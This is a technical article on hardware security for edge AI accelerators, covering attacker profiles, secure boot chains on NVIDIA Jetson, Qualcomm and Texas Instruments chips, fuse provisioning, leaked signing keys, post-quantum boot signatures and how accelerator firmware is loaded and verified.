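# Hardware security for edge AI accelerators: secure boot, firmware validation and patching

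## Edge AI devices and the people who attack them

Edge AI means running a trained neural network on the device that collects the data (an edge device), such as a security camera, a car or a heart monitor, instead of sending the data to a data centre. Local processing gives answers in real time, saves bandwidth, keeps private footage off the network and continues when the connection drops. It also puts the model, and the keys that protect it, in hardware that a stranger can take away. Hardware security for edge AI uses mechanisms in silicon and low-level software that are meant to let the device run only authorised software and to keep its model secret and intact.

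Edge AI security falls between the older fields of AI security, which has mostly dealt with corrupted training data and deceptive inputs, and embedded security, which has dealt with firmware, keys and communication protocols. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue that a model on an edge device needs both kinds of security, because its safety depends on the memory, the processor and the casing as much as on the neural network itself.

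### Inside a smart camera

The main component of a smart camera is a system on a chip (SoC), a single chip that holds the main processor, the accelerator and other units. The chip maker Hailo sells an SoC called the Hailo-15H for mid-range and high-end security cameras. It draws less than 5 watts, needs 2 GB of DRAM (working memory that loses its contents without power) and performs up to 20 trillion operations a second in its neural core. Hailo offers it with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion parameters that can describe a scene in words. The main processor has four Arm cores and runs Linux, according to Electronic Design's *AI Vision Processor Tackles 4K Images* (2023).

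An accelerator, or NPU (neural processing unit), is a processor, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks. It cannot do much alone. *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024) describes the NPU that AMD builds into processors for personal computers. A grid of small compute tiles does the arithmetic. A microcontroller (a very small processor) next to the grid runs the NPU's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or one of its units. The firmware divides the grid among programs and starts their jobs. The main processor runs a driver, the part of the operating system that operates a piece of hardware. The driver exchanges messages with the microcontroller through queues called mailboxes.

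One inference, meaning one pass of data through the network, goes like this:

1. Ahead of time, a compiler turns the network into a configuration for the grid and a list of control instructions.
2. The application opens a session with the driver. The driver reserves some columns of the grid, and the firmware creates an isolated context for the job.
3. The application copies the control instructions into a buffer in DRAM and submits a command with the addresses of the input, output and instruction buffers.
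4. The driver sends the command through a mailbox, and the microcontroller executes the control instructions.
5. These instructions start the DMA (direct memory access) engines, circuits that copy data between DRAM and the grid without the main processor.
6. When the instructions end, the microcontroller signals the driver, which wakes the application.

The traffic through DRAM matters most for security. AMD's grids have between 2.5 and 4 MB of shared on-chip memory. Three billion weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model computes) fill about 1.5 GB even at four bits each, so a model of that size has to stream in from DRAM piece by piece. In an SoC, the main processor normally uses the same DRAM (unified memory), so an IOMMU, which limits the memory addresses a device can reach, has to keep each job's copying inside that job's buffers.

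DRAM loses its contents when the power is off, so the camera stores everything it needs at start-up in flash memory: the operating system, the accelerator's firmware and the weights file. The camera maker Axis (2026) makes this flash a separate part outside the SoC. The SoC itself contains the boot ROM, which is the first code the chip runs and is fixed in the silicon at manufacture. It also contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Some Axis devices also have a secure element or a Trusted Platform Module on the circuit board. Both are small chips that store private keys and compute with them, so the keys never have to leave the chip.

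### Cards, modules and microcontrollers

Some accelerators are separate from the main processor's chip and come as an add-in card or module with its own controller. The Linux kernel documentation page *Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 (AIC100)* describes one such card, which has a management processor, up to 16 compute units and its own DRAM. The card doesn't store all of its own software, so at start-up it gets its runtime firmware from the host computer and validates it before the compute units start.

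Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera* documentation covers a much smaller module that follows a similar pattern. The accelerator sits in the image-sensor module, so the host computer receives the network's results along with the picture. When the camera starts, a driver on the host loads the firmware and the network file, and a microcontroller on the module passes them on. To avoid repeating the slow transfer, the module keeps recently used models in what Raspberry Pi describes as a 16 MB flash cache. The model is therefore stored on both the host and the module, and a thief who unplugs only the camera may leave with a copy, in whatever form the host sent it.

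The third form is a microcontroller with a small NPU, for devices that run one fixed program on very little power. STMicroelectronics' *How to build an AI application from scratch* explains that the STM32N6 has no internal flash, so the program and model usually sit in an external flash chip. Its main processor and NPU share one physical address space, without virtual addresses. By default, the main processor also does the scheduling that AMD leaves to a separate microcontroller, so whoever controls the main program largely controls the NPU. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU concepts* explains that the NPU does not recognise TrustZone, Arm's technology for building a TEE, so other circuits on the chip must restrict its access to memory. It also states that anyone with access to the board can observe the traffic between the chip and its external memory.

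### Hash, signature, encryption, authentication code

Nearly every protection for these devices combines four cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest, typically 256 bits. NIST, the US standards agency, considers a hash algorithm secure if it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest or to find two different messages with the same digest. Changing one of a model's three billion weights will almost certainly change its digest. But a hash alone does not protect against a deliberate attacker, because someone who can replace the file can often replace the digest beside it.

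A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key and builds the public key into every device. Axis signs its camera software in the usual way, by computing the hash of the software image, signing the hash with the private key and attaching the result. The camera computes the hash of the image again, uses the public key to recover the hash that Axis signed, and rejects the image if the two differ. A thief who reads the public key out of a stolen camera cannot use it to sign software, because that key can only verify signatures. Secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid, relies on this property.

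Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data, which is unreadable without it. On the STM32N6, the NPU can keep its weights encrypted in external flash and decrypt them as they arrive, which adds a delay of three or four clock cycles, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU*. But the device has to contain the key, so the key now needs protecting instead of the much larger weight file.

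A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from data and a secret key, often with a hash function. Someone who alters the data without the key cannot produce a matching tag. MACs need far less computation than signatures, which suits a small chip, but anyone who has the key to check a tag can also create one. If every camera in a product line held the same MAC key, an attacker who extracted it from one camera could forge updates for all of them. A manufacturer that sends software to a whole fleet therefore has good reason to sign it, and to give each device its own MAC key.

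### Four kinds of attacker

Whether any of this suffices depends on the attacker. Oesch and colleagues define four attacker profiles, roughly in order of the access each requires. The examples in the last column apply them to the camera.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | With a smart camera |
|---|---|---|
| A1, query access | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | Hold pictures up to the lens and note which ones raise an alert |
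| A2, software control | Control an application, the operating system or a driver outside the trusted area | Break into the camera's Linux system over the network |
| A3, device capture | Hold the device, read its storage, use debug interfaces, measure power use or radio emissions, attempt limited fault injection | Unscrew the camera from a wall and work on it at home |
| A4, laboratory access | Also open the chip's package and put probes on its circuits | Examine the bare silicon with specialist equipment |

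Oesch and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking in which a defence against A3 also stops A2. Fault injection, which disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings so that it computes wrongly, does not always require physical access. CLKSCREW, published in 2017, broke Arm's TrustZone, and Plundervolt, published in 2020, broke Intel's equivalent, SGX. Both attacks caused faults purely from software, through the processor's own power-management controls. The results apply to particular implementations, but they show that a remote attacker can sometimes use a physical effect. Conversely, a thief with a camera on the bench has full access to its casing and flash chip but may still have no control over what runs inside its TEE.

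A security claim is meaningful only if it states the attacker's budget as well as the attacker's profile. The budget includes the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. The number of measurements matters for attacks that use side channels, which are physical traces of computation such as power use or radio emission. Averaging *n* measurements of the same computation reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so an attacker with a million measurements faces a tenth of the noise that remains after ten thousand. A chip that passed a test with ten thousand measurements may therefore fail with a million. The number of devices matters because some attempts destroy the chip. An attacker with a single stolen camera gets one such attempt, while one who can buy the same model in a shop gets as many as they can pay for.

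Oesch and colleagues assume in their main scenario that the manufacturer and its release process are honest, and they treat supply-chain tampering and theft of the manufacturer's signing keys separately. They also note that an edge device depends on the networks it connects to. In 2021, attackers accessed 150,000 live customer cameras of the security company Verkada, along with audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. The company had neglected strong passwords, encryption of customer data and network controls. The attackers did not need physical access to the cameras, and better chips would not have fixed those failings.

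### What possession changes

Walls, guards and administrators protect a server in a data centre. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) contrasts these hardened facilities with the factories, public spaces and remote sites where edge devices work and where passers-by may be able to reach them. Someone trying to steal a model from a data centre usually has to attack the server over a network. An attacker holding an edge device such as a camera, who may be its lawful owner, controls its power supply and surroundings, can disconnect it from the network so that it can't send an alarm, and can repeat an attempt for weeks.

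An attacker who physically holds a device can bypass its software defences. Axis describes a thief who removes the flash memory from a camera's circuit board and reads it in a separate reader. The camera's passwords and access rules cannot protect the data, because the operating system that enforces them is not running. The data stays protected only if it is encrypted and the key is stored somewhere other than the flash.

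A stolen device can also put the rest of its fleet at risk. Devices in a fleet often run the same model, so a thief who has extracted it from one camera can use it to find adversarial examples, inputs altered so that the model misreads them, and then use them against all the cameras still in service. Oesch and colleagues conclude that defenders should assume a well-funded attacker will extract something from a captured device, and should limit the value of what can be extracted.

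Defenders have less to work with on edge devices than in a data centre. Sen and Dasgupta point out that protections compete with the model for power and memory, and that a mixture of hardware and software versions makes patching harder. Detecting an intrusion can also create a risk, because some chips erase their keys when their sensors register tampering. An attacker who can trigger that response on purpose can disable a device such as a heart monitor.

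### Goals that do not imply one another

NIST (2020) lists confidentiality, data integrity and source authentication as separate security services. For an edge AI device, the main goals are to keep the weights secret, keep them unaltered, run only authorised software and be able to recover a fleet after a compromise. A device can meet one of these goals without meeting the others.

Encrypted weights can still be altered. Axis encrypts the writable part of its cameras' storage with AES-XTS, a standard method for disks and flash memory, and presents this as protection against tampering as well as theft. XTS keeps data confidential but, as Dworkin writes in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, does not authenticate it. An attacker without the key cannot choose what an overwritten block will decrypt to, but decrypting it produces no error. If the block belonged to a weights file,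 the camera would keep running a damaged model unless another check caught the change.

Slalom, a research system from 2019, verifies a model's results but doesn't keep its weights secret. It runs a small trusted program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator outside it, and checks the results that come back. A tampered computation would fail the check. But the accelerator needs the weights in readable form, which leaves them exposed.

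Authorised software does not guarantee a sound model either. Secure boot on an Axis camera protects the installed operating system but not the configuration, so a weights file kept in the same writable storage as the configuration would need its own check. Even a signature on the weights shows only who released them. If someone inserts a backdoor into the model before the manufacturer signs it, every camera in the fleet will accept it as genuine.

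Recovery is a separate goal because the other three sometimes fail. Once a manufacturer learns that an attacker has a camera, perhaps through attestation (signed evidence from a device about the software and data it has loaded), it can revoke that camera's credentials and refuse it further updates and keys. This protects the next version of the model, but not the weights the attacker has already copied.

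## How secure boot checks each piece of software

When a camera or robot powers on, it loads its software from a flash chip that an attacker may have rewritten. The boot ROM is the only code the attacker can't have changed, so secure boot starts there and continues stage by stage until the operating system is running. Arm's *Platform Security Boot Guide* (2020), a set of requirements for companies that build devices on Arm processors, calls this sequence a chain of trust. Each stage must authenticate all the software it loads, because a single unchecked program would let an attacker take over from that point on.

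Secure boot uses several stages, though one would be simpler, because nobody can patch a boot ROM. Arm therefore favours moving complicated jobs, such as restoring a backup image, into a later stage that an update can fix. Splitting the process also lets the chip maker and the device maker, which are usually different companies, each write and sign their own stage.

### The acceptance rule

The boot ROM reads four things from flash: the next stage's image *m*, a block of metadata *d* describing it, a signature *s* and the manufacturer's public key *pk*. The chip itself supplies a hash *F*, which the manufacturer burned into fuses at the factory, and the lowest version number *v*₀ that the device still accepts. With H as the hash function and ∧ meaning "and", a complete rule is:

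run *m* only if [H(*pk*) = *F*] ∧ [Verify(*pk*, H(*m*, *d*), *s*) = true] ∧ [*d* fits this device and boot stage] ∧ [version(*d*) ≥ *v*₀]

Comparing H(*pk*) with *F* stops the device from accepting malicious software that an attacker has signed with their own key pair. The signature would verify against the attacker's public key, so the device has to check the key as well as the signature. The fuses could hold the key itself, but Arm notes that a hash takes up less of the chip's scarce permanent storage.

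Verifying the signature detects any change made to the image or its metadata after the manufacturer signed them. The metadata check rejects genuine software loaded in the wrong place. For example, Arm lists an attack in which someone remotely disables a device by sending it an unmodified update meant for different hardware. The version check rejects old releases with known vulnerabilities, as long as the device can prevent *v*₀ from decreasing.

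Once the new stage is running, it checks the next stage in the same way. It can use a key stored in its own code instead of one in the fuses, because the previous check already covered that code. If a check fails, the device must not run the image, but it may log the failure, reset or try another copy.

The image's location during the check also matters. Qualcomm's loader copies each part of the image from flash, which it treats as untrusted, into protected memory, then checks and runs that copy. If a loader instead checked the image in flash and then read it again, an attacker who had put a device between the flash chip and the processor could supply different data on the second read.

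Arm's guide does not cover some attacks, including disturbing the power supply during start-up, reading keys through side channels and probing the silicon. A device that meets all the guide's requirements will reject altered software on its flash chip, but it may still run that software if an attacker makes the processor get the comparison wrong during the check.

### From power-on to Linux on an NVIDIA Jetson

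NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers for robots, drones and cameras. The sequence below is for the Orin generation and follows NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*. The rule for the first check comes from NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept*.

1. Two small processors start, one for boot and power management and one for security. The main processor stays off.
2. The boot ROM sets up the storage and reads a configuration table, which gives the size, load address and hash of the next components. On a production board, this table must carry a valid signature, and the hash of the public key that comes with it must match the fuses.
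3. The security processor, which holds the keys and handles authentication and decryption, checks the first bootloader, MB1. NVIDIA signs and encrypts MB1 with a key of its own.
4. MB1 runs in memory inside the chip, because the DRAM isn't working yet. It starts the DRAM, sets up the chip's internal firewalls and loads firmware for other units. According to NVIDIA's *Microboot 1 and PSC-BL1*, that includes authenticating the firmware of the built-in graphics processor, which does much of the neural-network work on these chips.
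5. The main processor starts and runs the next bootloader, MB2, followed by UEFI, an industry-standard layer between firmware and operating systems.
6. UEFI checks the operating system's loader against a separate set of keys and starts Linux.

The flash can hold up to four complete sets of boot software. If one set fails, the system resets and tries the next, so a faulty update need not leave a robot in the field unable to boot.

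NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow*, written for car computers from the same chip families, explains that NVIDIA and the device manufacturer both sign the early bootloaders, while the manufacturer alone signs the configuration tables and everything that runs on the main processor. Someone who stole only the manufacturer's key therefore could not replace the early bootloaders, but could replace UEFI and Linux and so control nearly everything of value on a camera.

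NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes a chain of checks in two parts. The fuse-based checks end at the bootloader, and UEFI then verifies the software that follows with its own keys. The manufacturer has to enable each part separately. If it burns the fuses but doesn't enable UEFI's checks, the device will verify its firmware but start any operating system without verifying it.

### What the fuses hold

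The manufacturer sets up a Jetson by writing a file of fuse values and burning them into the chip. These are the main fuses on Orin, as NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* lists them:

| Fuse | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PublicKeyHash | 64 bytes | Hash of the manufacturer's public key (*F* in the rule above) |
| SecureBootKey | 32 bytes | Secret key that decrypts boot images |
| OemK1 | 32 bytes | Secret key for protecting stored data, such as further keys |
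| BootSecurityInfo | 4 bytes | Settings, including the type of signature and whether boot images are encrypted |
| ArmJtagDisable | 1 bit set | Turns off the debug port |
| SecurityMode | 1 bit | Closes the configuration |

OemK1 is used after the boot checks, and NVIDIA requires it for the module's secure storage. On Thor, the generation after Orin, a similar fused key encrypts and signs a small file called the encrypted key blob. In NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor*, that file contains one key, which protects UEFI's stored settings against tampering. The manufacturer can change the keys in the file later, unlike keys in fuses.

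A fuse bit can go from 0 to 1 but never back. In NVIDIA's example, a fuse field that holds 1 can still become 3 or 5, but not 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0. A programmed chip therefore can't be made blank again, but someone could still set more bits. Once the SecurityMode fuse is set to 1, the chip prevents this by blocking further writes to all fuses except some reserved for the manufacturer.

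NVIDIA's tool burns the fuses in the order the file lists them and does not check whether one depends on another, so a wrong order can leave the module unusable. The tool therefore has a dry-run mode that sends the values to the chip without burning them.

### Qualcomm's chain of certificates

On a Jetson Orin, the fuses identify the key that signs the boot software. Qualcomm adds a level, which *Secure Boot and Image Authentication* (Kannisto, 2024) describes in detail. Qualcomm's fuses hold the hash of a root certificate, a file that contains the manufacturer's top-level public key. The root key signs a second certificate for a working key, which signs the software. Some older products put a third certificate between the two.

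To check an image, the chip hashes the root certificate, compares the result with the value stored in its fuses, and uses the root's public key to verify the next certificate. It checks the image's signature with the key from the last certificate. The signature covers the metadata and a table with a hash of each segment of the file, so the chip can load the segments one at a time and check each against the table.

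The extra level lets the manufacturer keep the root key offline and use it only to certify working keys. If a signing server fails and its key is lost, the manufacturer can certify a new one without changing any device in the field. But Qualcomm's certificates don't limit what a working key can sign, so any working key can sign any image, from a camera's radio firmware to its trusted execution environment. The manufacturer has to enforce such limits in its own signing system.

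Qualcomm requires two signatures on images that several parties depend on, such as the trusted execution environment. Its own signature leads back to a hash in the boot ROM, and the manufacturer's leads back to the fuses. The second signature adds little start-up time because both cover the same hash table and most of the work is hashing the segments.

Qualcomm's metadata also restricts where an image can run. It specifies the type of software and up to 12 compatible chip versions, and it can include a product number or the serial number of a single chip. Kannisto gives the example of a manufacturer that builds a phone and a security camera on the same SoC. Product numbers keep each device from running the other's software, even though both trust the same root certificate.

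### Development units and production units

Engineers need development devices that let them run unfinished software and inspect memory, but both abilities would be serious security risks in a product on sale. Fuses in the chip distinguish development devices from products. Qualcomm's *Enable secure boot* states that the company's edge chips guarantee secure boot only after the manufacturer has blown the fuses; before then, the secure boot mechanism is present but provides no protection.

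Qualcomm also has a reversible state, though a limited one. A manufacturer can blow a lifecycle fuse to move a device into a development class, where it accepts images made for test farms or factory calibration. The device can return to the production class once. NVIDIA's guides describe no such class, but a Jetson can end up between the two states. A developer's forum post, *Unable to burn SecurityMode fuse on Jetson Orin NX*, describes a module with its keys burned but SecurityMode still at 0, because the command finished without setting it. NVIDIA requires the first configuration table to be signed on boards with SecurityMode set, so a factory needs to read this fuse back from every unit rather than rely on the tool's exit message.

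Debug ports also need protection, because an attacker can use one to change the software in memory after every signature check has passed. JTAG, the most common debug port, gives engineers access to a chip's registers and memory. The manufacturer can close the port on Orin with a single fuse. Qualcomm's *Set the QFPROM fuses*, which covers its chips for cameras and robots, lists separate fuse bits for different parts of the chip. Some disable debugging that can alter execution, and others disable debugging that only observes it. Several of Qualcomm's own fuses can override the manufacturer's choice.

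Permanently closing a debug port also makes faulty products hard to diagnose. *Security Enablers on Jacinto™ 7 Processors* (Reis, 2021) describes a compromise on Texas Instruments' Jacinto 7 chips for cars. On the secure versions, JTAG is off by default, but an engineer can open it with a signed certificate that is valid for only one chip. A leaked certificate therefore unlocks one device instead of a product line. A manufacturer that wants no exceptions can still disable the port with a fuse.

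A Jetson can also start in recovery mode, in which it accepts boot software from a computer over USB, so a technician can revive a module with corrupt flash. Once the fuses are set, the signature check still applies in this mode, so the technician needs the manufacturer's signing keys, and the encryption key too if the device uses one. But recovery mode lets anyone who holds the device send data to code that nobody can patch. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) reported a flaw at this level in seven older Qualcomm chip lines that lets an attacker with physical access bypass the secure boot chain.

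The factory is a risk as well, because someone there has to handle the secret fuse values. NVIDIA's tool can send these values to the chip unencrypted during development, but for production the manufacturer encrypts them first. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes how the chip then decrypts them using a built-in key, so a contractor can burn the fuses without seeing the values.

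### Why encrypt software that is already signed

Signed software is still readable, so anyone who removes the flash chip can copy the boot code, search it for mistakes or load it onto cloned hardware. Arm recommends encrypting images to protect against this kind of reverse engineering. A Jetson stores the encryption key in its SecureBootKey fuse, and Texas Instruments offers optional AES-256 encryption of the bootloader.

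Encryption cannot replace the signature. If a whole fleet shares one decryption key, an attacker who extracts it from one unit can produce correctly encrypted software for all of them, just as with a shared MAC key. If the manufacturer also signs the software, an attacker with the decryption key can read the code but still cannot make the devices accept a modified version.

Encrypting the boot software does not encrypt the model's weights, which are usually loaded from an ordinary Linux file long after the boot stages have finished.

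### Signed software can still be dangerous

As with a weights file, a valid signature on boot software shows only who released it. The software may still have bugs, and the signer may never have meant it for customers.

Software can pass a signature check and still be unsafe. PC Gamer's *Systems that have a secure boot process, in reality, do not* reports that the security company Eclypsium found that about 200,000 Framework laptops and desktops running Linux had shipped with signed UEFI shells. These diagnostic tools included commands for reading and writing memory, which an attacker could use to undermine Secure Boot (UEFI's name for its signature check). The shells passed the check because their signatures were valid, but they could do more than a production machine should allow.

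The chain can also leave some software unchecked. IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) examined a Lenovo ThinkPad P16s on which AMD's hardware check was working. The early firmware then used a list of hashes to check the rest, but the list left out one part of the flash, and nothing protected the list from changes. IOActive replaced a driver in the unchecked part, and the laptop loaded the replacement. Lenovo published an advisory and fixed the flaw in firmware updates. The same gap could appear on any edge device whose maker adds a component and forgets to extend the check to it.

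### Guarding and losing the signing keys

These checks are secure only if the manufacturer keeps its private keys secret. *RTFM* (2024), a study of the secure-boot documentation that IoT platform companies give to developers, states this condition explicitly. Manufacturers usually protect the keys with a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that signs files without releasing the key. Arm recommends one for the root key, which a manufacturer needs only a few times. Qualcomm's standard signing tool, however, works with keys stored on the engineer's computer, and Qualcomm warns that these keys can leak during and after signing. NVIDIA added support for signing boot images with an HSM in version 36.4.4 of its Jetson software.

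A UEFI computer has a platform key at the top of its key hierarchy. Whoever holds the private half can authorise changes to the lists of signers that the computer accepts. In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a failure to protect such keys. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) reports that someone working for several US device manufacturers put one such key in a public GitHub repository in December 2022. Secure Boot on more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro depended on that key.

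Binarly then found that, besides the leaks, many manufacturers had shipped products with test keys that the firmware supplier AMI meant them to replace, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Candid.Technology reported that an untrusted platform key was used in more than 10 per cent of Binarly's collection of tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Attackers did not need to break any cryptography to take advantage of these keys.

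Edge devices face the same risk. A Jetson uses UEFI keys of this kind in the last step of its start-up. NVIDIA's sample fuse files also contain values for secret keys, with a warning that they are for demonstration only. A manufacturer that copied them into a product would be using keys that anyone can read on NVIDIA's website.

A manufacturer's options after a key leaks depend on where the device stores the key. UEFI keys sit in rewritable storage, so a firmware update can replace a leaked platform key, provided that the manufacturer issues the update and owners install it. A leak is much worse when the key is anchored in fuses. In slides for the security conference RSAC (2025), a Binarly researcher explained that computers remained exposed to leaked keys for Boot Guard, Intel's hardware check of the firmware, years after the leak because the hash is in the fuses and nobody can change it.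 In a review of failures across the industry, Pagani (2025), also of Binarly, listed as another obstacle that the lists of revoked software computers use to reject signed but dangerous programs differ from one machine to another.

Chip makers have responded by having device manufacturers prepare several keys before the first device ships. Thor accepts up to 16. Its fuses hold a single hash computed from the hashes of all 16 keys. Any of the keys can sign boot software, and the manufacturer can revoke the first 15, but only if it enabled revocation when it burned the fuses. NVIDIA advises generating all 16 keys at the start because none can be added later. Arm notes that on simpler chips with one fused key, the key cannot be revoked.

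### How many devices use it

No one seems to have published a figure for the share of edge AI devices that ship with secure boot enabled. The available evidence is a survey of laptops and a few observations, none of which is encouraging.

IOActive checked AMD laptops from several manufacturers and found that almost none had AMD's hardware-based check enabled, though the processors supported it. Acer replied that the feature was optional and that it did not regard its absence as a vulnerability. Lenovo had made it standard on consumer laptops in 2022 but did not want to enable it on older ones, in case something went wrong for customers. Huawei had no plan to change anything and asked IOActive not to disclose the matter.

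IOActive also noted that an attacker could burn the blank fuses with the check switched off and the configuration locked, which would leave that AMD laptop permanently unprotected.

For smaller devices, the evidence is anecdotal. In *You can't build a great IoT system without a strong foundation*, Tierney (2020) wrote, from a security testing company's experience, that many products contain suitable security hardware that the manufacturer never used. A researcher writing as hhj4ck found a payment terminal whose Qualcomm chip had unblown fuses.

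*Unveiling IoT Security in Reality*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, is the largest study, with 8,432 firmware images for microcontrollers from at least 11 chip makers. It reports a lack of firmware protection and little use of other defences. But an update file does not reveal whether a given device had its fuses burned. The researchers also identified images by traces in the code, which encryption would hide, so the sample probably leans towards less protected products. The study supports the view that poor protection is common, but does not give a rate.

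### Signatures that a quantum computer cannot forge

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, the two signature methods in general use for secure boot, by calculating the private key from the public key, which comes with every boot image. Manufacturers can replace a vulnerable method on a web server in an afternoon, but not in a boot ROM, which verifies only the signature types built into it. A car or an industrial robot sold today may still be running in twenty years, so its signature method has to stay secure for that long. The risk starts only when a large enough quantum computer exists, so devices retired before then are unaffected.

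The replacements are larger. ML-DSA is a general-purpose signature scheme based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. The sizes below are for typical settings and follow from each scheme's standard.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | No |
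| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | No |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | No |
| LMS | 56 | 1,452 | Yes |
| XMSS | 68 | 2,500 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Yes |

An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 50 times as long as an ECDSA P-256 signature. The extra length matters for the first checks, which run in a small memory inside the chip before DRAM works, but it is trivial next to an operating system of many megabytes. Qualcomm's loader, for instance, rejects an image if the part containing its signatures and certificates does not fit in the space reserved for it. The fuses need no extra room because they store a hash of the key, which has the same length whatever the key's size.

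LMS and XMSS have small public keys, and their security depends on little beyond the hash function that secure boot already needs. Unlike ML-DSA, they require the manufacturer to use a new one-time key for each signature, because signing two different images with the same one can allow forgeries. With the settings in the table, a key pair lasts for 1,024 signatures, which is plenty for boot software. But a manufacturer that restores its signing key from an old backup may reuse one-time keys without noticing.

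Of the three chip families described above, only Jetson's documentation lists a quantum-resistant option. Orin and Thor both accept XMSS, but NVIDIA does not list LMS or ML-DSA. Qualcomm's 2024 design uses ECDSA P-384 on every chip with the new image format, and Texas Instruments' Jacinto 7 supports RSA and ECDSA.

The two Jetson generations differ in how easily a manufacturer can switch signature types. On Orin, the BootSecurityInfo fuse selects the type, so the manufacturer chooses it in the factory. On Thor, the type depends on which of the 16 keys signed the image. NVIDIA's sample list has twelve RSA and ECDSA keys followed by four XMSS keys. A manufacturer could sign with ECDSA today, move to XMSS in a later update and revoke the twelve older keys. Revoking all twelve is essential because an attacker with a quantum computer can use any one the device still accepts.

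The same reasoning applies to the whole chain. In NVIDIA's guide for Thor, the UEFI keys, which protect the step from firmware to Linux, are 2,048-bit RSA keys. If a manufacturer followed the guide exactly and signed its early boot software with XMSS, an attacker with a quantum computer could still replace the operating system.

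## How the accelerator's own firmware is loaded and checked

When secure boot finishes, a camera or robot is running an operating system that its manufacturer signed, but its accelerator may still be off. Most accelerators have their own controller, which needs firmware before it can accept work. The host (the main processor and its operating system) often supplies this firmware every time the accelerator starts. Verifying the operating system therefore does not guarantee that the accelerator's firmware has been verified, and a device that has to prove its state to others must account for the accelerator separately.

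Some designs avoid the extra step. The Jetson Orin checks its graphics firmware during the main start-up sequence, and the STM32N6's main processor schedules the NPU's work by default.

### AMD reloads the firmware after every sleep

AMD's processors contain a Platform Security Processor (PSP), a separate core for security tasks, and the NPU's driver relies on it to start the NPU. Santan describes the sequence:

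1. The driver uses the PSP to load the signed NPU firmware and start the NPU's microcontroller.
2. The driver waits for a signal, in an agreed location, that the microcontroller is running.
3. When the whole chip suspends, the NPU switches off.
4. After the chip resumes, the driver loads the firmware through the PSP again and waits for the same signal.

A laptop may repeat the last two steps several times a day, long after its boot checks have finished. By then an attacker may control the operating system, including the driver. If the driver checked the signature, the attacker could remove the check. The PSP runs outside the operating system, so it should still reject altered firmware. However, the attacker can withhold the firmware and leave the NPU switched off.

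Santan does not mention rollback protection for the NPU, so an attacker may be able to supply an older, genuine AMD release with a known bug.

### Qualcomm's card has no boot flash

Qualcomm's AIC100 card stores even less of its own software. It starts as follows, according to the Linux kernel documentation:

1. The card runs its boot ROM, which sets up the PCIe link, the high-speed connection between card and host.
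2. The host gives the ROM the location of a loader.
3. The ROM copies the loader from the host, validates it and runs it.
4. The loader starts the card's DRAM and most of the remaining hardware, then fetches the runtime firmware from the host.
5. Once the loader has validated the runtime firmware, it takes the compute units out of reset and starts the card's management software.

Someone who steals only the card gets no runtime firmware from it, and the manufacturer can update the firmware by replacing files on the host. But the card depends completely on the host. A compromised host should not be able to make the card run altered firmware, but it can prevent the card from starting. The documentation does not specify which keys the card uses or whether it rejects old firmware releases.

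The same product family includes the SA9000P, part of Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride platform for cars. Control messages to and from the SA9000P must carry a CRC, a checksum that detects accidental errors on the link. Like a hash without a signature, a CRC does not stop a deliberate attacker.

### Hailo offers two sources

The Hailo-8 is a separate accelerator for cameras, drones and factory equipment. According to its datasheet (Hailo, 2026), the chip's ROM either fetches the firmware from the host over PCIe or loads it from a flash chip, and the board's designer selects the method with a configuration pin. In both cases, the firmware runs on two small Arm processors that Hailo reserves for it.

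Hailo's chip supports secure boot and can permanently store a hash that the customer provides. This hash can serve as a root of trust, much like the key hash in a Jetson's fuses. Hailo does not specify whether secure boot is on by default, so a device maker needs to test whether the chip rejects altered firmware.

The Hailo-8 can also execute firmware directly from flash instead of copying it into internal memory first. This saves memory, but unless the chip also checks what it reads from flash during execution, it loses the protection that Qualcomm's loader gets by copying an image before checking it.

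| Accelerator | Where the firmware comes from | What checks it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD NPU | The host, at start-up and after each resume | The PSP | Applications' compiled models; no documented rollback protection |
| Qualcomm AIC100 | The host, at every start | The boot ROM checks the loader, which checks the runtime firmware | Users' compiled models; no documented rollback protection |
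| Hailo-8, started from the host | The host, over PCIe | The chip, if secure boot is on | Compiled models; the default secure boot setting |
| Hailo-8, started from flash | A flash chip on the board | The chip, if secure boot is on | As above, plus later reads if the firmware runs directly from flash |

### Unsigned code on a signed controller

None of these checks covers the neural network, which is partly a program once compiled. On AMD's NPU, the grid configuration that an application supplies includes the code that each compute tile runs, and the control instructions are a program for the microcontroller. Santan mentions a signature on the firmware but not on the grid configuration or the control instructions. The compilers are open source, so anyone can write code for the tiles. Qualcomm likewise lets users compile their own programs for the AIC100, including programs unrelated to neural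 networks.

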